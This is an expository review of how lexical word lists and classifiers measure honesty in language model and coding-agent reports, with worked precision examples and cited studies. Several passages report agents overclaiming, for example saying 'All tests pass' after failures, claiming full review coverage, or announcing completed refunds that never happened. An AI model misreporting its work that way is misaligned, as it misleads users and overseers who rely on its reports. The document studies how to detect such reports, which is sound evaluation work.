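# Validity of lexical classifiers as measures of honesty in language model outputs

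## What a lexical honesty classifier measures

A lexical classifier is a rule or model that labels a text from its words or phrases alone, without checking the text against the facts. The simplest kind is a list of words or search patterns, used by a program that labels every text containing one of them. A more elaborate kind learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each word. Researchers have applied both to the output of language models to find dishonest or exaggerated statements. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2026 and concerns agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands or operate other software for a user. An agent usually ends with a final report telling the user what it did. Few users follow the individual steps, so the report often becomes the main account of the work, as Yang, He and colleagues observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful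 Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026).

### One sentence, two agents

Suppose two coding agents finish the same task and each reports, "All tests pass." Agent A ran the test suite and every test passed. Agent B ran it, saw four failures and wrote the sentence anyway. A classifier that uses only the text must give both reports the same label, so it is wrong about Agent A if it labels them dishonest and wrong about Agent B if it doesn't. A longer word list or more training data would not help, because the difference between the agents is in their test logs, which the classifier doesn't receive.

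Honesty depends on how a statement relates to what the speaker believes or what the speaker's record shows, whereas vocabulary is a property of the statement alone. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) builds this relation into the scoring rule of a benchmark. Each of its 100 tasks gives a model a user's request and the trace of a tool that has already failed. Annotators have a separate note of the evidence needed for a legitimate claim of completion. A claim is unsupported if it needs evidence that the trace lacks. After a crashed test run, "the tests pass" is unsupported even if the code is flawless, but the same words would be a fair report if the trace showed a successful run.

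The text doesn't show a model's motive either. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model could produce the same output because it lacks the information and fills the gap with something plausible, because it has mixed evidence and goes along with what the user seems to think, or because it has an objective that the user's false belief would serve.

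A lexical score can still be a useful proxy for honesty where wording and honesty are correlated. A classifier that reads only the text gives every occurrence of the same text the same label. If a share p of those occurrences is dishonest, the classifier's error rate on that text is at least the smaller of p and 1 − p. For example, if agents write "All tests pass" a thousand times and 300 of those reports are dishonest, every possible lexical classifier mislabels at least 300 of them. But real reports vary in wording. If dishonest reports tend to contain phrases that are rare in honest ones, p is close to 0 or 1 for most texts and the classifier can do well. The strength of this correlation depends on the agents and their tasks, and can change when either does.

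The link between word choice and honesty can depend on the domain. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) trained word-frequency models on simulated customer-service conversations to detect false success, meaning an agent's claim of completion that the database contradicts. Such models are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest item scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with 0.5 as chance. A simple linear model reached 0.85 on unseen tasks from the same business domains, but about 0.70 when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Advani attributes the drop to vocabulary specific to each domain, which means the model had partly learned how agents write in the domain it was trained on.

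### Honesty, accuracy, calibration and overclaiming

"Honesty" can refer to several different properties, and a score can track one of them while missing the rest. Here, honesty means asserting only what the speaker believes or what the evidence available to it supports. Accuracy means agreement with the facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of language models designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy.

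A false statement can be honest. For example, an agent runs a test suite, the test runner prints that everything passed, and the agent reports, "All tests pass." But a configuration error that didn't show in the output made the runner skip a folder containing two tests that would have failed. The report is false but honest, because it matched the evidence the agent had.

A true statement can also mislead. Suppose an agent runs three of 212 tests and writes, "The tests I ran all pass." The statement is true, but most readers will infer that the other 209 pass too. Shi and colleagues call this pragmatic distortion. They surveyed 50 benchmarks related to deception and found that all of them test for fabricated content, but only three touch on pragmatic distortion and none focuses on it. The agent's statement is honest in the narrow sense defined above, so anyone who wants a score to count it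 as dishonest has to decide that before building the score.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. A model that claims 90% confidence is well calibrated if it is right nine times in ten. If it sincerely claims 90% but is right half the time, it is badly calibrated but still honest. The two terms are sometimes confused. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), for example, includes an "honesty" task in which a model gives a one-word answer and a confidence from 0 to 10. Scoring relies partly on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The distinction matters for word lists because many include hedges, words such as "probably" or "may" that mark uncertainty. Counting hedges indicates how confident a text sounds, but judging whether that confidence was justified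 also requires the correct answers.

An overclaim is a statement that reports more work, success or certainty than the available record supports. Identifying one does not require determining what the model believes, which is difficult. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a prompt intended to make a model lie may simply change what the model believes, in which case its false answer is better described as honest. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, therefore require no inference about intent. They count an overclaim when evidence in the agent's own context contradicts the action or level of completion it asserts. Yang and colleagues also include claims that go beyond the record without contradicting it, but note that such claims are not necessarily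 false. For example, an agent may write "All tests pass" without running the tests and still be correct.

Overclaiming is also separate from failing at the task, since an agent can report unfinished work accurately or describe successful work wrongly. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues reproduce, an agent edited a database's start-up routine and assured the user that the change made certain tables exist. The agent did make the edit, but the routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run because each began with a comment. The assurance contains no suspicious vocabulary, and another agent could have written it about a repair that worked.

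These choices of definition can change the ranking of models. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review sets of files and used the tool calls to check which files had entered each agent's context. Of 774 incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed full coverage and another 27.5% left the gap unmentioned. Grok-4.6 made the explicit claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, compared with 59.0% for Claude Opus 5, so it looks much more honest. If leaving the gap unmentioned also counts as dishonest, the order reverses, because Grok-4.6 rises to 75.6% while Claude Opus 5, which never left a gap unmentioned, stays at 59.0%.

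A lexical classifier is poorly suited to measuring honesty in the broader sense that includes omissions, because an omission leaves no words to match. The classifier could label as dishonest any report that lacks a disclosure such as "I did not open", but it would then also mislabel reports from agents that read every file and had nothing to disclose.

### Four rates from one table

A flag is the classifier's verdict that a text is dishonest or overclaims. The ground truth is the label used to check the flag, and it has to come from a source other than the classifier. The invented counts below describe 100 final reports, of which 80 are dishonest. That is roughly the share of misleading reports among the incomplete reviews that Smyth and colleagues collected.

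| | Dishonest (ground truth) | Honest (ground truth) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

- The base rate is the true share of dishonest reports: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged reports that are in fact dishonest: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Sensitivity is the share of dishonest reports that the classifier flags: 40 of 80, or 50%.
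- The false positive rate is the share of honest reports that the classifier flags: 10 of 20, or 50%.

A precision of 80% sounds respectable. Yet this classifier misses half the dishonest reports and flags half the honest ones, which is what tossing a coin over each report would do on average. Its precision comes entirely from the base rate. Writing b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate,

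precision = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f).

When s and f are equal, as they are for a coin, the formula reduces to b. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 sampled work reports, or 37%, and on reports like those the same coin would have a precision of 37%. (Nor is the share of flagged reports, 50% in the table, an estimate of the base rate until someone corrects it for both kinds of error.)

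A classifier can also combine low precision with a low false positive rate. Advani set one of his word-frequency detectors to flag the top-scoring 10% of conversations, and it caught 72% of the false successes with a precision of 50%. His corpus holds 616 false successes and 8,146 genuine ones, a base rate of 7%. These figures imply a false positive rate of only about 5%. Whether that is a good result depends on whom the errors affect. Half the flags a reviewer checks would be false alarms, but an agent that did its job has only about a one in twenty chance of being flagged.

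Comparisons between instruments can also mislead when the base rates differ. Advani compares the detector with the best language-model judge he tried, a language model prompted to label another model's output. At the same 10% flag rate, the judge had a precision of 58% and a sensitivity of 13%, compared with a sensitivity of 72% for the detector. He concludes that the detector recovers several times as many false successes for the same reviewing effort. But flag rate times precision must equal base rate times sensitivity, since both give the share of all conversations that are dishonest and flagged. The detector's figures therefore imply a base rate of 7%, while the judge's imply about 45%, which fits the smaller, roughly balanced sample on which Advani ran the judges. With 45% of conversations dishonest, even a perfect instrument limited to flagging 10% could catch no more than 22% of them.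 The judge may well be the weaker instrument, but the gap between the two sensitivities overstates the difference.

### Whether the score measures what its name says

Psychologists and social scientists use the term "construct" for a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as personality or ideology. Construct validity is the degree to which a score gives evidence for claims about the construct it is named after. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the articles offered at least some evidence of construct validity. In *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) list deception among the concepts for which existing measurements often have weak construct validity.

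Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat the evaluation of AI systems as measurement in this sense and distinguish four levels. For a lexical score, the background concept is honesty, in all its disputed meanings. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, such as "the final report claims an action that the agent's record contradicts". The instrument is the word list and its counting rule, and the measurement is the resulting number. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. A list of suspicious phrases labelled "dishonesty score" makes the same jump, so nobody can tell whether a bad result comes from a poor definition or from poor patterns.

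Their running example measures text that demeans a social group by counting linguistic patterns, such as equating the group with an animal. Researchers often define demeaning text by the presence of these patterns, so counting them comes close to observing it directly. Dishonesty differs because no phrase defines it. "Successfully completed" is dishonest only when the work was not completed, so the case for a lexical honesty score depends on evidence that the wording correlates with the facts in the population being measured.

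That evidence takes two basic forms, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) identifies as the core of the original idea. Convergent validity means that the score agrees with other measures of the same construct, such as a comparison of reports with tool logs. Discriminant validity means that the score does not merely reproduce a measure of something else. For a lexical honesty score, the obvious alternatives are confident tone and success at the task. If confident reports score equally high whether or not the work was done, the score measures confidence. Wallach and colleagues add that validity established in one context has to be examined again in the next, and the fall in Advani's results between airline and retail conversations supports their point.

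A fixed word list gives the same text the same score every time, but this does not show that the score measures honesty. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), this kind of reliability is necessary but not sufficient, because a benchmark can reproduce its score while systematically leaving out part of what it should cover.

### Why people use lexical scores anyway

The most obvious reason to use a lexical classifier is speed. Advani's detector took 1.19 milliseconds per conversation on an ordinary processor, compared with about 4,000 milliseconds for a call to a language-model judge. Processed one at a time, a million conversations would take about 20 minutes with the detector and 46 days with the judge. The detector is fast enough for an operator to score every conversation instead of a sample.

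A lexical score is also easy to inspect. With a word list, anyone can see which phrase triggered a flag, and with a linear word-frequency model, anyone can look up a word's weight and dispute it. If "all set" turns out to flag honest reports, the maintainer can delete it from the list and rescore the whole archive.

Finally, it needs no second model, whose own errors would enter the measurement. Those errors can affect the very claims being checked. Three of the judges that Advani tested rated conversations with assertive completion language 0.27 to 0.36 points more "completed" on average than those with admissions of failure, regardless of the actual outcome. He nevertheless recommends his detector only for triage, to pick the conversations that a person should read.

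## How the word lists are built

Whoever builds a word list has to decide what unit of text to label, which phrases count, how to treat negated or quoted phrases, how many matches trigger a flag, and when to stop revising the list. Two researchers who both count "overconfident phrases" in the same reports can get different results if they make these decisions differently.

### From a unit of text to a frozen list

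The unit is the stretch of text that receives one label, such as a sentence, a final report or the whole transcript of a session. A sentence is the easiest to check because it usually makes only one or two claims to compare with a log. But its meaning may depend on the sentences around it, as when "All tests pass" comes just before "I disabled the two that failed." A final report includes such qualifications and is also what the user reads. A transcript also contains the user's requests and tool output, so a search of the whole transcript will find "all tests passed" where the test runner printed it. The builder has to restrict the search to the agent's own words.

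Longer units of text are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. Suppose that one match is enough to flag a report and that each honest sentence has a 2% chance of containing a match. If matches in different sentences are independent, the chance of flagging an honest report of n sentences is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 33% for a report of 20 sentences. Dividing the number of matches by the number of words reduces this problem, but then a single blatant overclaim in a long report hardly affects the score.

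The phrases in a word list can come from theory, from reading reports, or from comparing word frequencies in honest and dishonest examples. The way a program matches them also affects the count. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a person questions two language models to find the deceptive one. Its program searches the models' answers for 19 Italian hedges as substrings, so a hedge can match inside a longer word. For example, "penso" ("I think") occurs inside "compenso" ("payment"), and "credo" ("I believe") occurs inside "credono" ("they believe"). The list also includes both "non ricordo" ("I don't remember") and "non ricordo esattamente" ("I don't remember exactly"), so a program that counts each entry separately scores the longer phrase as two hedges. Matching whole words fixes the first problem, and counting only the longest match fixes the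 second.

A phrase can also appear in a sentence that denies it, such as "I could not confirm that all tests pass." A simple remedy is to ignore a match when a word like "not" or "no" comes shortly before it, but this also discards the match in "No errors, all tests pass", where the "no" makes the claim stronger. An agent may also repeat the user's instruction to make sure that "all tests pass". The program can skip text inside quotation marks and code blocks, but it will still count an instruction that the agent repeats without them.

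The program flags an output when its number of matches reaches a threshold, or its number of points if some phrases count for more than others. Raising the threshold can only remove flags, so it can lower the false positive rate but can also lower sensitivity. The right threshold depends on how harmful false positives and false negatives are.

Finally, the builder freezes the list by fixing the phrases, the matching rules and the threshold before looking at the reports that will test them. Otherwise, the builder may be tempted to edit the list after each false alarm, and the final error rate would then be measured on reports that helped to shape the list. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) froze their rules for recognising hedges and refusals before they collected any answers, and their program records which rule triggered each label.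 In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) suggest freezing trained models before testing them on newly collected data. The builder can improve a frozen list later, but the new version needs new test reports.

### A small list applied to three sentences

The following list for overclaiming is invented. Its unit is the sentence.

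- "All tests pass" and "everything works" earn two points each.
- "Successfully", "fully", "verified" and "confirmed" earn one point each.
- Text in quotation marks earns nothing, and neither does a match that begins within five words after "not", "never" or "cannot".
- A sentence with two or more points gets a flag.

| Sentence | Points | Flag | What the agent's record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I successfully migrated the database and verified every table." | 2 | Yes | The migration finished, and the agent queried every table. |
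| "I could not confirm that all tests pass." | 0 | No | The test runner crashed. |
| "The migration is done and the new tables are in place." | 0 | No | The migration stopped with an error message, which the agent read. |

The list flags an honest sentence and misses the only dishonest one. It classifies the second sentence correctly only because of the negation rule. Without that rule, "all tests pass" would have scored two points.

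The obvious fixes would introduce new errors. Adding "is done" and "in place" to the list would flag the third sentence, but also honest reports of finished migrations that use the same words. Raising the threshold to three points would clear the first sentence, but also a bare "All tests pass" from an agent that never ran the tests.

### Completion phrases and admissions of ignorance

Confident completion phrases such as "successfully" or "fully tested" are the core of an overclaiming list. The usual justification comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that conversation depends on shared expectations, including that people don't assert things without evidence. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, takes this to mean that the strength of an assertion should match what the speaker knows. A reader who sees "fully verified" will assume that the agent checked its work.

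This explains why an unsupported "fully verified" misleads people, but not whether the phrase is more common in unsupported reports than in supported ones. Advani's study of customer-service agents covers both completion language and admissions of failure. Such admissions are a natural second set of patterns for a word list because they should count in the agent's favour.

Researchers have also used word lists to detect admissions of ignorance. In *Alignment for Honesty* (2024), Yang, Chern and colleagues trained language models to answer the questions they could answer and decline the rest. They used a short list of strings to detect when a model declined, including "i apologize", "not aware of", "not familiar with" and "i'm not able to". They used OpenAI's ChatGPT only to check whether answers were correct.

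The list does not include "I don't know", so a reply such as "I don't know who wrote that paper" would count as a wrong answer if it contained none of the listed strings. On one of the test sets, which asks about scientific papers that the model cannot have seen, it would count as a hallucination. The training examples taught models to decline with the sentence "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question", which contains two of the strings. The list therefore favors the trained models over an untrained model that declines in its own words, and some of the measured improvement may be a change of wording. Finding out how much would require rereading the untrained model's answers.

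The same team also noticed that a model occasionally used one of these strings and then gave the correct answer. Their rules label such a response as an admission of ignorance, but they count it as correct when measuring accuracy. The phrase works as a hedge in these cases, and a list with a single category for hedges and admissions of ignorance can't be used to separate them.

Şenol and colleagues asked 14 models 3,000 questions about invented people and places, events after the model's training data ended, obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. Fixed rules sorted each response into one of four groups: the model abstained, hedged, gave an unqualified correct answer, or gave an unqualified wrong one. Abstaining and hedging both raised the honesty score. Freezing the rules prevented the researchers from tuning them to the results. After the study, two people labelled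 560 of the responses by hand without knowing which model had written each one. Compared with their labels, the automated ones exaggerated the differences between models.

### Hedges count for honesty in some lists and against it in others

In the RogueAI game, hedging was a sign of the deceptive agent. Visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 about a fictional crime, asking each up to four questions, and then chose one to shut off. One agent had instructions to always tell the truth, while the other had permission to lie. Candussio and colleagues counted words and punctuation in 2,269 answers.

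| Average per answer | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Answers with at least one hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |

A statistical model that used hedges, question marks, ellipses and length identified the deceptive agent in 75.6% of games, compared with 56.6% for the players. Its task was easier than classifying final reports would be, because it could compare two agents in the same game and only had to choose which one was deceptive. A program that judged single answers and labelled every answer with a hedge deceptive would flag 29.8% of the deceptive agent's answers and 16.6% of the truthful agent's. With equal numbers of each, it would be right about 57% of the time.

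Even those figures describe the agent's role rather than its statements. The deceptive agent was free to tell the truth, and nobody labelled individual answers as lies. In all three of the game's scenarios, the agent also had instructions to "divert" if the player asked a particular incriminating question. That instruction may have produced some of the agent's hedging and many of the questions it asked in return. If so, an agent that lied without the instruction could sound quite different.

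Still, the result conflicts with an overclaiming list, which treats confident wording as a warning sign and hedging as reassuring. Both could be right in their own settings. A suspect benefits from vagueness, because a definite statement gives the detective something to check. An agent reporting on its work is more likely to satisfy the user by sounding certain. If this explanation is correct, what "probably" indicates about honesty depends on what the speaker stands to gain from being vague, and a list built for one situation could score hedges the wrong way in the other.

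Research on human deception contains the same conflict. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) reproduces a widely used catalogue of verbal signs of lying, which includes more frequent use of both hedges, such as "possibly" and "maybe", and words of certainty, such as "definitely" and "absolutely". A liar may hedge to avoid commitment or express certainty to sound convincing. But a list that counts both kinds of word together will flag cautious writers as well as confident ones. It is safer to count each kind separately and test whether it is more common in honest or dishonest reports from the agents being studied.

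Bakhshi tries to resolve the conflict by dividing hedges into two kinds. "Genuine" markers connect a claim to evidence or give it a definite strength, as in "Judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond". "Performed" markers, such as "admits no easy answers" or "from a certain perspective", only sound uncertain. He applied the scheme to 225 argumentative texts, 75 each by human experts, other people and language models. The models' texts had 0.114 performed markers per sentence, about twice as many as the experts' (0.057) or the other people's (0.058).

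A person or a language model has to judge whether each marker is present, so this scheme is not strictly a word list. Bakhshi used a language model and did not formally test its agreement with human annotators. He also did not check whether the claims in the texts were true, so the scheme measures a style of writing that might accompany dishonesty. One of his examples of performed hesitancy is "It depends on how one defines causation", which a philosopher could write honestly. The models' prompt told them to engage honestly with uncertainty, but the human writers had no such instruction, which also weakens the comparison between them. Bakhshi thinks this instruction probably reduced the models' performed hesitancy, but it might equally have encouraged them to add phrases that merely sound uncertain.

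His summary score also shows how much a small choice in a formula can matter. If g is the number of genuine markers per sentence and p the number of performed ones, he computes

ratio = g / (p + 1).

Adding 1 to the denominator avoids division by zero, but p is close to 0.1 or less, so the denominator is close to 1 and the "ratio" is almost the same as g. On this score the experts come first (0.267), followed by the language models (0.217) and the non-experts (0.172). Dividing the average g by the average p, without adding 1, gives about 5.0 for the experts, 3.1 for the non-experts and 2.1 for the models, which moves the models from second place to last.

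### What research on human lies contributes

Many cues for dishonest language come from studies of people, and researchers have often counted them with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). This program has a dictionary for each of its psychological and grammatical categories and calculates the percentage of a text's words in each. For instance, "remember" and "forget" count as memory words, and "if", "or" and "something" as tentative ones. These dictionaries can misclassify words in coding agents' reports, where the "if" in a sentence about an "if" statement counts as tentative.

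Velutharambath and colleagues review the theories behind the cues. According to one, lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, so liars use simpler sentences and fewer words that draw distinctions, such as "except" and "without". According to another, liars protect themselves by distancing themselves from the lie, so they use "I" less and hedge more. In reality monitoring theory, memories of real events contain more sensory detail, places and times than invented ones. The verifiability approach predicts that liars avoid details that others could check.

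Most of these theories concern human memory, effort and fear of consequences, and it isn't clear what would correspond to them in a language model. The verifiability approach seems the easiest to transfer. An agent that ran a test suite can state the command and the number of tests, and someone can check both. But a model can also produce a plausible number of tests without running any, so counting such details can't replace checking them.

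Even for people, single cues are weak. Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the average difference between lies and truths on one LIWC-type cue is g = 0.26, where g is the gap between the two averages in units of standard deviation. They convert this into accuracy with the formula

accuracy = Φ(g/2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The formula describes what happens with equal numbers of lies and truths if the scores form two bell curves and the threshold lies halfway between them. For g = 0.26 it gives 55.2%, about five points better than a coin.

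Combining many cues improves accuracy. Loconte and colleagues pooled the results of 3,653 classifiers on 97 datasets of human statements and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% for equal numbers of lies and truths. Newer methods have added little. Embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers, were only 1.5 percentage points more accurate than dictionary-type features. Transformer models such as BERT, which researchers mostly trained further on examples of lies, were 3.5 points more accurate than simpler statistical models, but large language models, mostly used with just a prompt, were 1.2 points less accurate.

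The 74.4% may also flatter the classifiers. Only 12.46% of the 289 reports in the review used statements whose truth someone could fully verify, and accuracy fell by up to 4.7 points when researchers tested a classifier on a different dataset from the one that trained it. About a quarter of the reports relied on collections of hotel reviews in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers. A classifier can do well on such data by learning how the two groups of writers differ, whether or not it has learned anything about lying. (The review left out deception by language models altogether, so its average is not a forecast for agents' reports.)

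Lies that are mostly true are even harder to detect. In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) asked about a thousand people to describe a real event from their lives and also to write a version with lies that would benefit them, such as by getting them a bigger insurance payment. On average, lies made up a third of the words in the deceptive versions. Across all the events, the LIWC category that differed most was social words, which were more common in the truthful versions by 0.26 standard deviations. A classifier using all the LIWC categories reached 58% accuracy, and the best language model, trained on these stories, reached 64%. An older model that had scored 79% on other kinds of lies scored only 56% here. Overclaims by agents often mix truth and falsehood in the same way, with one unsupported sentence in an otherwise accurate report.

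*A personal model of trumpery* (Van Der Zee, Poppe and colleagues, 2018) suggests that a word list may work better if it is fitted to a single speaker. The researchers used the *Washington Post*'s fact-checks to label 447 tweets by Donald Trump, then US president, as correct or incorrect. Their model, which mostly uses LIWC categories, classified 73% of these tweets correctly and did equally well on 464 tweets from another period. But only 22.8% of the tweets in the second set were incorrect, so calling every tweet correct would have been right 77% of the time. The researchers had set the threshold at the base rate in the first set, 29.5%, which they considered a tougher test because it narrows the model's lead over random guessing. With a threshold of 50%, accuracy on the second set rose to 78%, barely above that 77%. The fact-checks show whether a tweet was false but not whether its author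 knew, so the labels are only a proxy for honesty. The incorrect tweets also contained more tentative words than the correct ones, whereas earlier research had found fewer such words in lies, so a general list based on that research would have wrongly counted tentative words as evidence that a tweet was correct.

The strongest challenge to the cues comes from Velutharambath and colleagues, who separated lying from being wrong. They asked people, in German and English, to argue for a given statement and to report whether they believed it. A text counted as deceptive if the writer argued against their own belief, even if the statement was true. The usual verbal cues had almost no correlation with deception in any of the three resulting datasets, and several kinds of classifier performed close to chance. Some cues worked weakly on other English datasets, but the useful ones differed between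 datasets. The team suspects that earlier successes were due in large part to how researchers collected their data. A cue from this literature is therefore at best a candidate for a word list for agents, to be kept or discarded based on how it performs on the agents' own reports.

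## Why honest statements are flagged, and how often

A cue for dishonesty is useful only if it is more common in dishonest reports than in honest ones. Many phrases on word lists fail this test because honest agents also need them, for example to report that they finished their work.

### How an honest sentence triggers a flag

Advani published the patterns he used to find claims of completion in customer-service conversations. They match phrases such as "successfully", "has been", "is cancelled", "all set" and "refund of" before a dollar amount. The example sentences below are invented, and all are honest.

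"Your refund of $245 has been processed" contains two matches. If the refund is in the database, the sentence is true, and the agent could hardly report the refund without such a phrase. Editing the list can't solve this, because removing "has been" would also let through the false claims that use it.

"The fare rules do not allow a refund of $245" also matches. A negation rule would help with that sentence, but not with "Your card has been declined", which contains "has been" and reports a failure without using "not".

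An agent may also mention a claim without making it, as in "You asked me to confirm that your order is cancelled, but it is still active." Plans can also be mistaken for claims. *CogEEGAgent* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that analyses recordings of the brain's electrical activity. A checking program searches the agent's text for phrases that announce a statistically significant result and records a failure if the log contains no matching test. Before running any test, such an agent might write, "Next I will check whether the difference is significant." A pattern that looked only for "difference is significant" would match this plan, even though it reports no result.

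Any word list that treats hedges as a sign of evasion will produce false positives. It would flag an agent's statement that "The money will probably reach your account by Friday," even though the agent doesn't control the bank and leaving out "probably" would make the sentence less honest. Even the truthful agent in the detective game run by Candussio and colleagues sometimes hedged.

Finally, an agent may disclose a problem in words that aren't on the list. Suppose a score counts a risk as concealed unless the report includes a phrase such as "shall I proceed". An agent that stops and writes "Decision needed from a person before I delete anything" has disclosed the risk and asked for permission, but gets the same score as an agent that said nothing. Small details of a pattern can also cause misses. Advani's pattern for apologies, as printed in his appendix, requires a space after the "I",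 so it matches "I am sorry" but not "I'm sorry".

All of these errors become more likely when someone applies a word list from one field to another. The best-known example, from finance, concerns tone rather than honesty. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (2011), Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald examined the annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008. Researchers had been using a general-purpose dictionary to count negative words in such reports, but almost three-quarters of the words it counted are not usually negative in finance. Examples include "liability", "tax" and "cost", since a company that mentions its tax liabilities is not necessarily reporting bad news. Software also has such words, as in "I fixed the error that killed the server process", which sounds alarming but reports a success.

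### A rate for honest admissions of failure

No one appears to have published a false positive rate for a pure word list on a large set of outputs verified as honest. The best substitutes are rates that readers can calculate from the counts published in studies that used patterns for other purposes.

Advani used his patterns to label runs in a corpus of 9,876 simulated conversations between an agent and a customer. At the end of each run, a program compares the database with the state that the task required. This comparison shows that 1,730 runs failed, but not whether the agent admitted it. Advani therefore searched the closing message of each failed run with the completion patterns and with patterns for admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot", "unable to process", "transferring you to a human" and "shall I proceed".

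| Completion pattern matches | Admission pattern matches | Label | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | False success | 616 |
| No | Yes | Honest failure | 753 |
| Both match, or neither does | | Ambiguous | 361 |

A human annotator then read 100 of the runs labelled false success and 100 of those labelled honest failure, labelling each before seeing the program's label. The annotator agreed with 92 of the false-success labels and 91 of the honest-failure labels.

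These figures are enough to estimate how often the patterns flag an agent that admitted its failure. Assume that every label the annotator rejected belonged in the opposite class, and leave out the ambiguous runs. Then 8% of the 616 false-success labels, or about 49, went to honest failures. Another 685 honest failures, 91% of 753, got the right label. So

false positive rate = 49 / (49 + 685) ≈ 7%.

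On the same assumption, the patterns caught about 89% of the false successes, which is a good result for two sets of phrases applied without access to the database.

The 7% is probably a little too high for these runs, because the annotator did not put every rejected label in the opposite class. Of the 17 disagreements, 11 were over messages the annotator called ambiguous, and another four were over messages labelled false success in which a hedge followed the claim. If only those four count as honest failures, the rate falls to between 3% and 4%. The sample is also small, so eight rejected labels in 100 would be unsurprising if the true share were anywhere from about 4% to 15%. That range alone puts the false positive rate between 4% and 12%.

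The false positive rate also varies by domain. The runs cover airline, retail and telecom tasks. Only 15 of the telecom failures got the false-success label, so at most 15 of the estimated 49 false positives came from telecom and at least 34 came from the other two domains. Airline and retail together had about 400 messages labelled honest failure, and telecom had about 350. If the annotator's 91% also applies to these messages, the false positive rate was at least 8% in airline and retail combined and no more than about 5% in telecom.

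A list containing only Advani's completion phrases can flag honest messages that the full method classifies as ambiguous. For example, "Your cancellation has been submitted, but I am unable to process the refund" matches both sets of patterns, so Advani classifies it as ambiguous, but the simpler list would flag it. Advani gives one combined count for messages that match both sets and messages that match neither, so the effect on the false positive rate is uncertain. If all 361 ambiguous messages were honest, the simpler list would flag 410 of about 1,096 honest messages (37%) if they all matched both sets, and between 4% and 5% if they all matched neither.

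The sample contained only messages on which the patterns had given a definite answer, which also makes the patterns look better compared with other instruments. The patterns agreed with the annotator on 91.5% of the 200 runs, while GPT-5, given the same runs and definitions, agreed on 83.5%.

A false-success label can also be wrong because the database comparison covers the whole task. Suppose a customer asks for a refund and a new booking, and the agent completes only the refund. The run counts as a failure, so if the agent closes with "Your refund has been processed", the patterns label a true sentence as a false success. The message may still mislead the customer by not mentioning that the booking wasn't made.

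### The same patterns on successful runs

Advani used the database to identify failed runs, then applied the patterns only to those runs to find claims of completion. The patterns weren't needed for successful runs, because a claim of completion can't be a false success when the task is complete.

A monitoring system that reads only the text has to score every closing message, including those from successful runs. The corpus contains 8,146 successful runs, almost five for every failure, and Advani does not report how often the patterns match their closing messages. The table below shows how much depends on that rate. The shares in the left-hand column are invented, and the other columns combine them with the estimates for failed runs, again leaving out the ambiguous ones. The table treats every successful run as honest.

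| Share of successful runs flagged | False positive rate among all honest runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 46% | 12% |
| 90% | 83% | 7% |

In the bottom row, the precision is almost the same as the base rate, so a flag provides almost no information. The true share could be far from any of these values. "Has been" and "successfully" were among the most informative features in one of Advani's trained detectors, which suggests that successful and falsely successful runs differ in wording. But that ranking doesn't show how common the phrases are in either group, so it can't be used to estimate the true share.

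### Completion claims by coding agents

For coding agents, published counts do allow an estimate that includes successful work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested whether a file of coding rules controls what agents do by giving four agents small programming tasks with and without such a file. Each task had three steps. After each step, Dhuri's software ran tests that the agent could not read and searched the agent's final message for phrases claiming completion. Dhuri read every match.

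A message counts as an overclaim in this study if it claims completion while fewer than half of the hidden tests pass. Of the 504 messages in the main part of the study, 209 claimed completion, and 11 of those were overclaims. A word list that flagged every completion claim would have been right 11 times and wrong 198 times, a precision of 5%.

| Agent | Messages that were not overclaims | Of these, messages claiming completion | Share |
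|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 180 | 18 | 10% |
| Codex CLI | 97 | 63 | 65% |
| Gemini CLI | 108 | 52 | 48% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 108 | 65 | 60% |
| All four | 493 | 198 | 40% |

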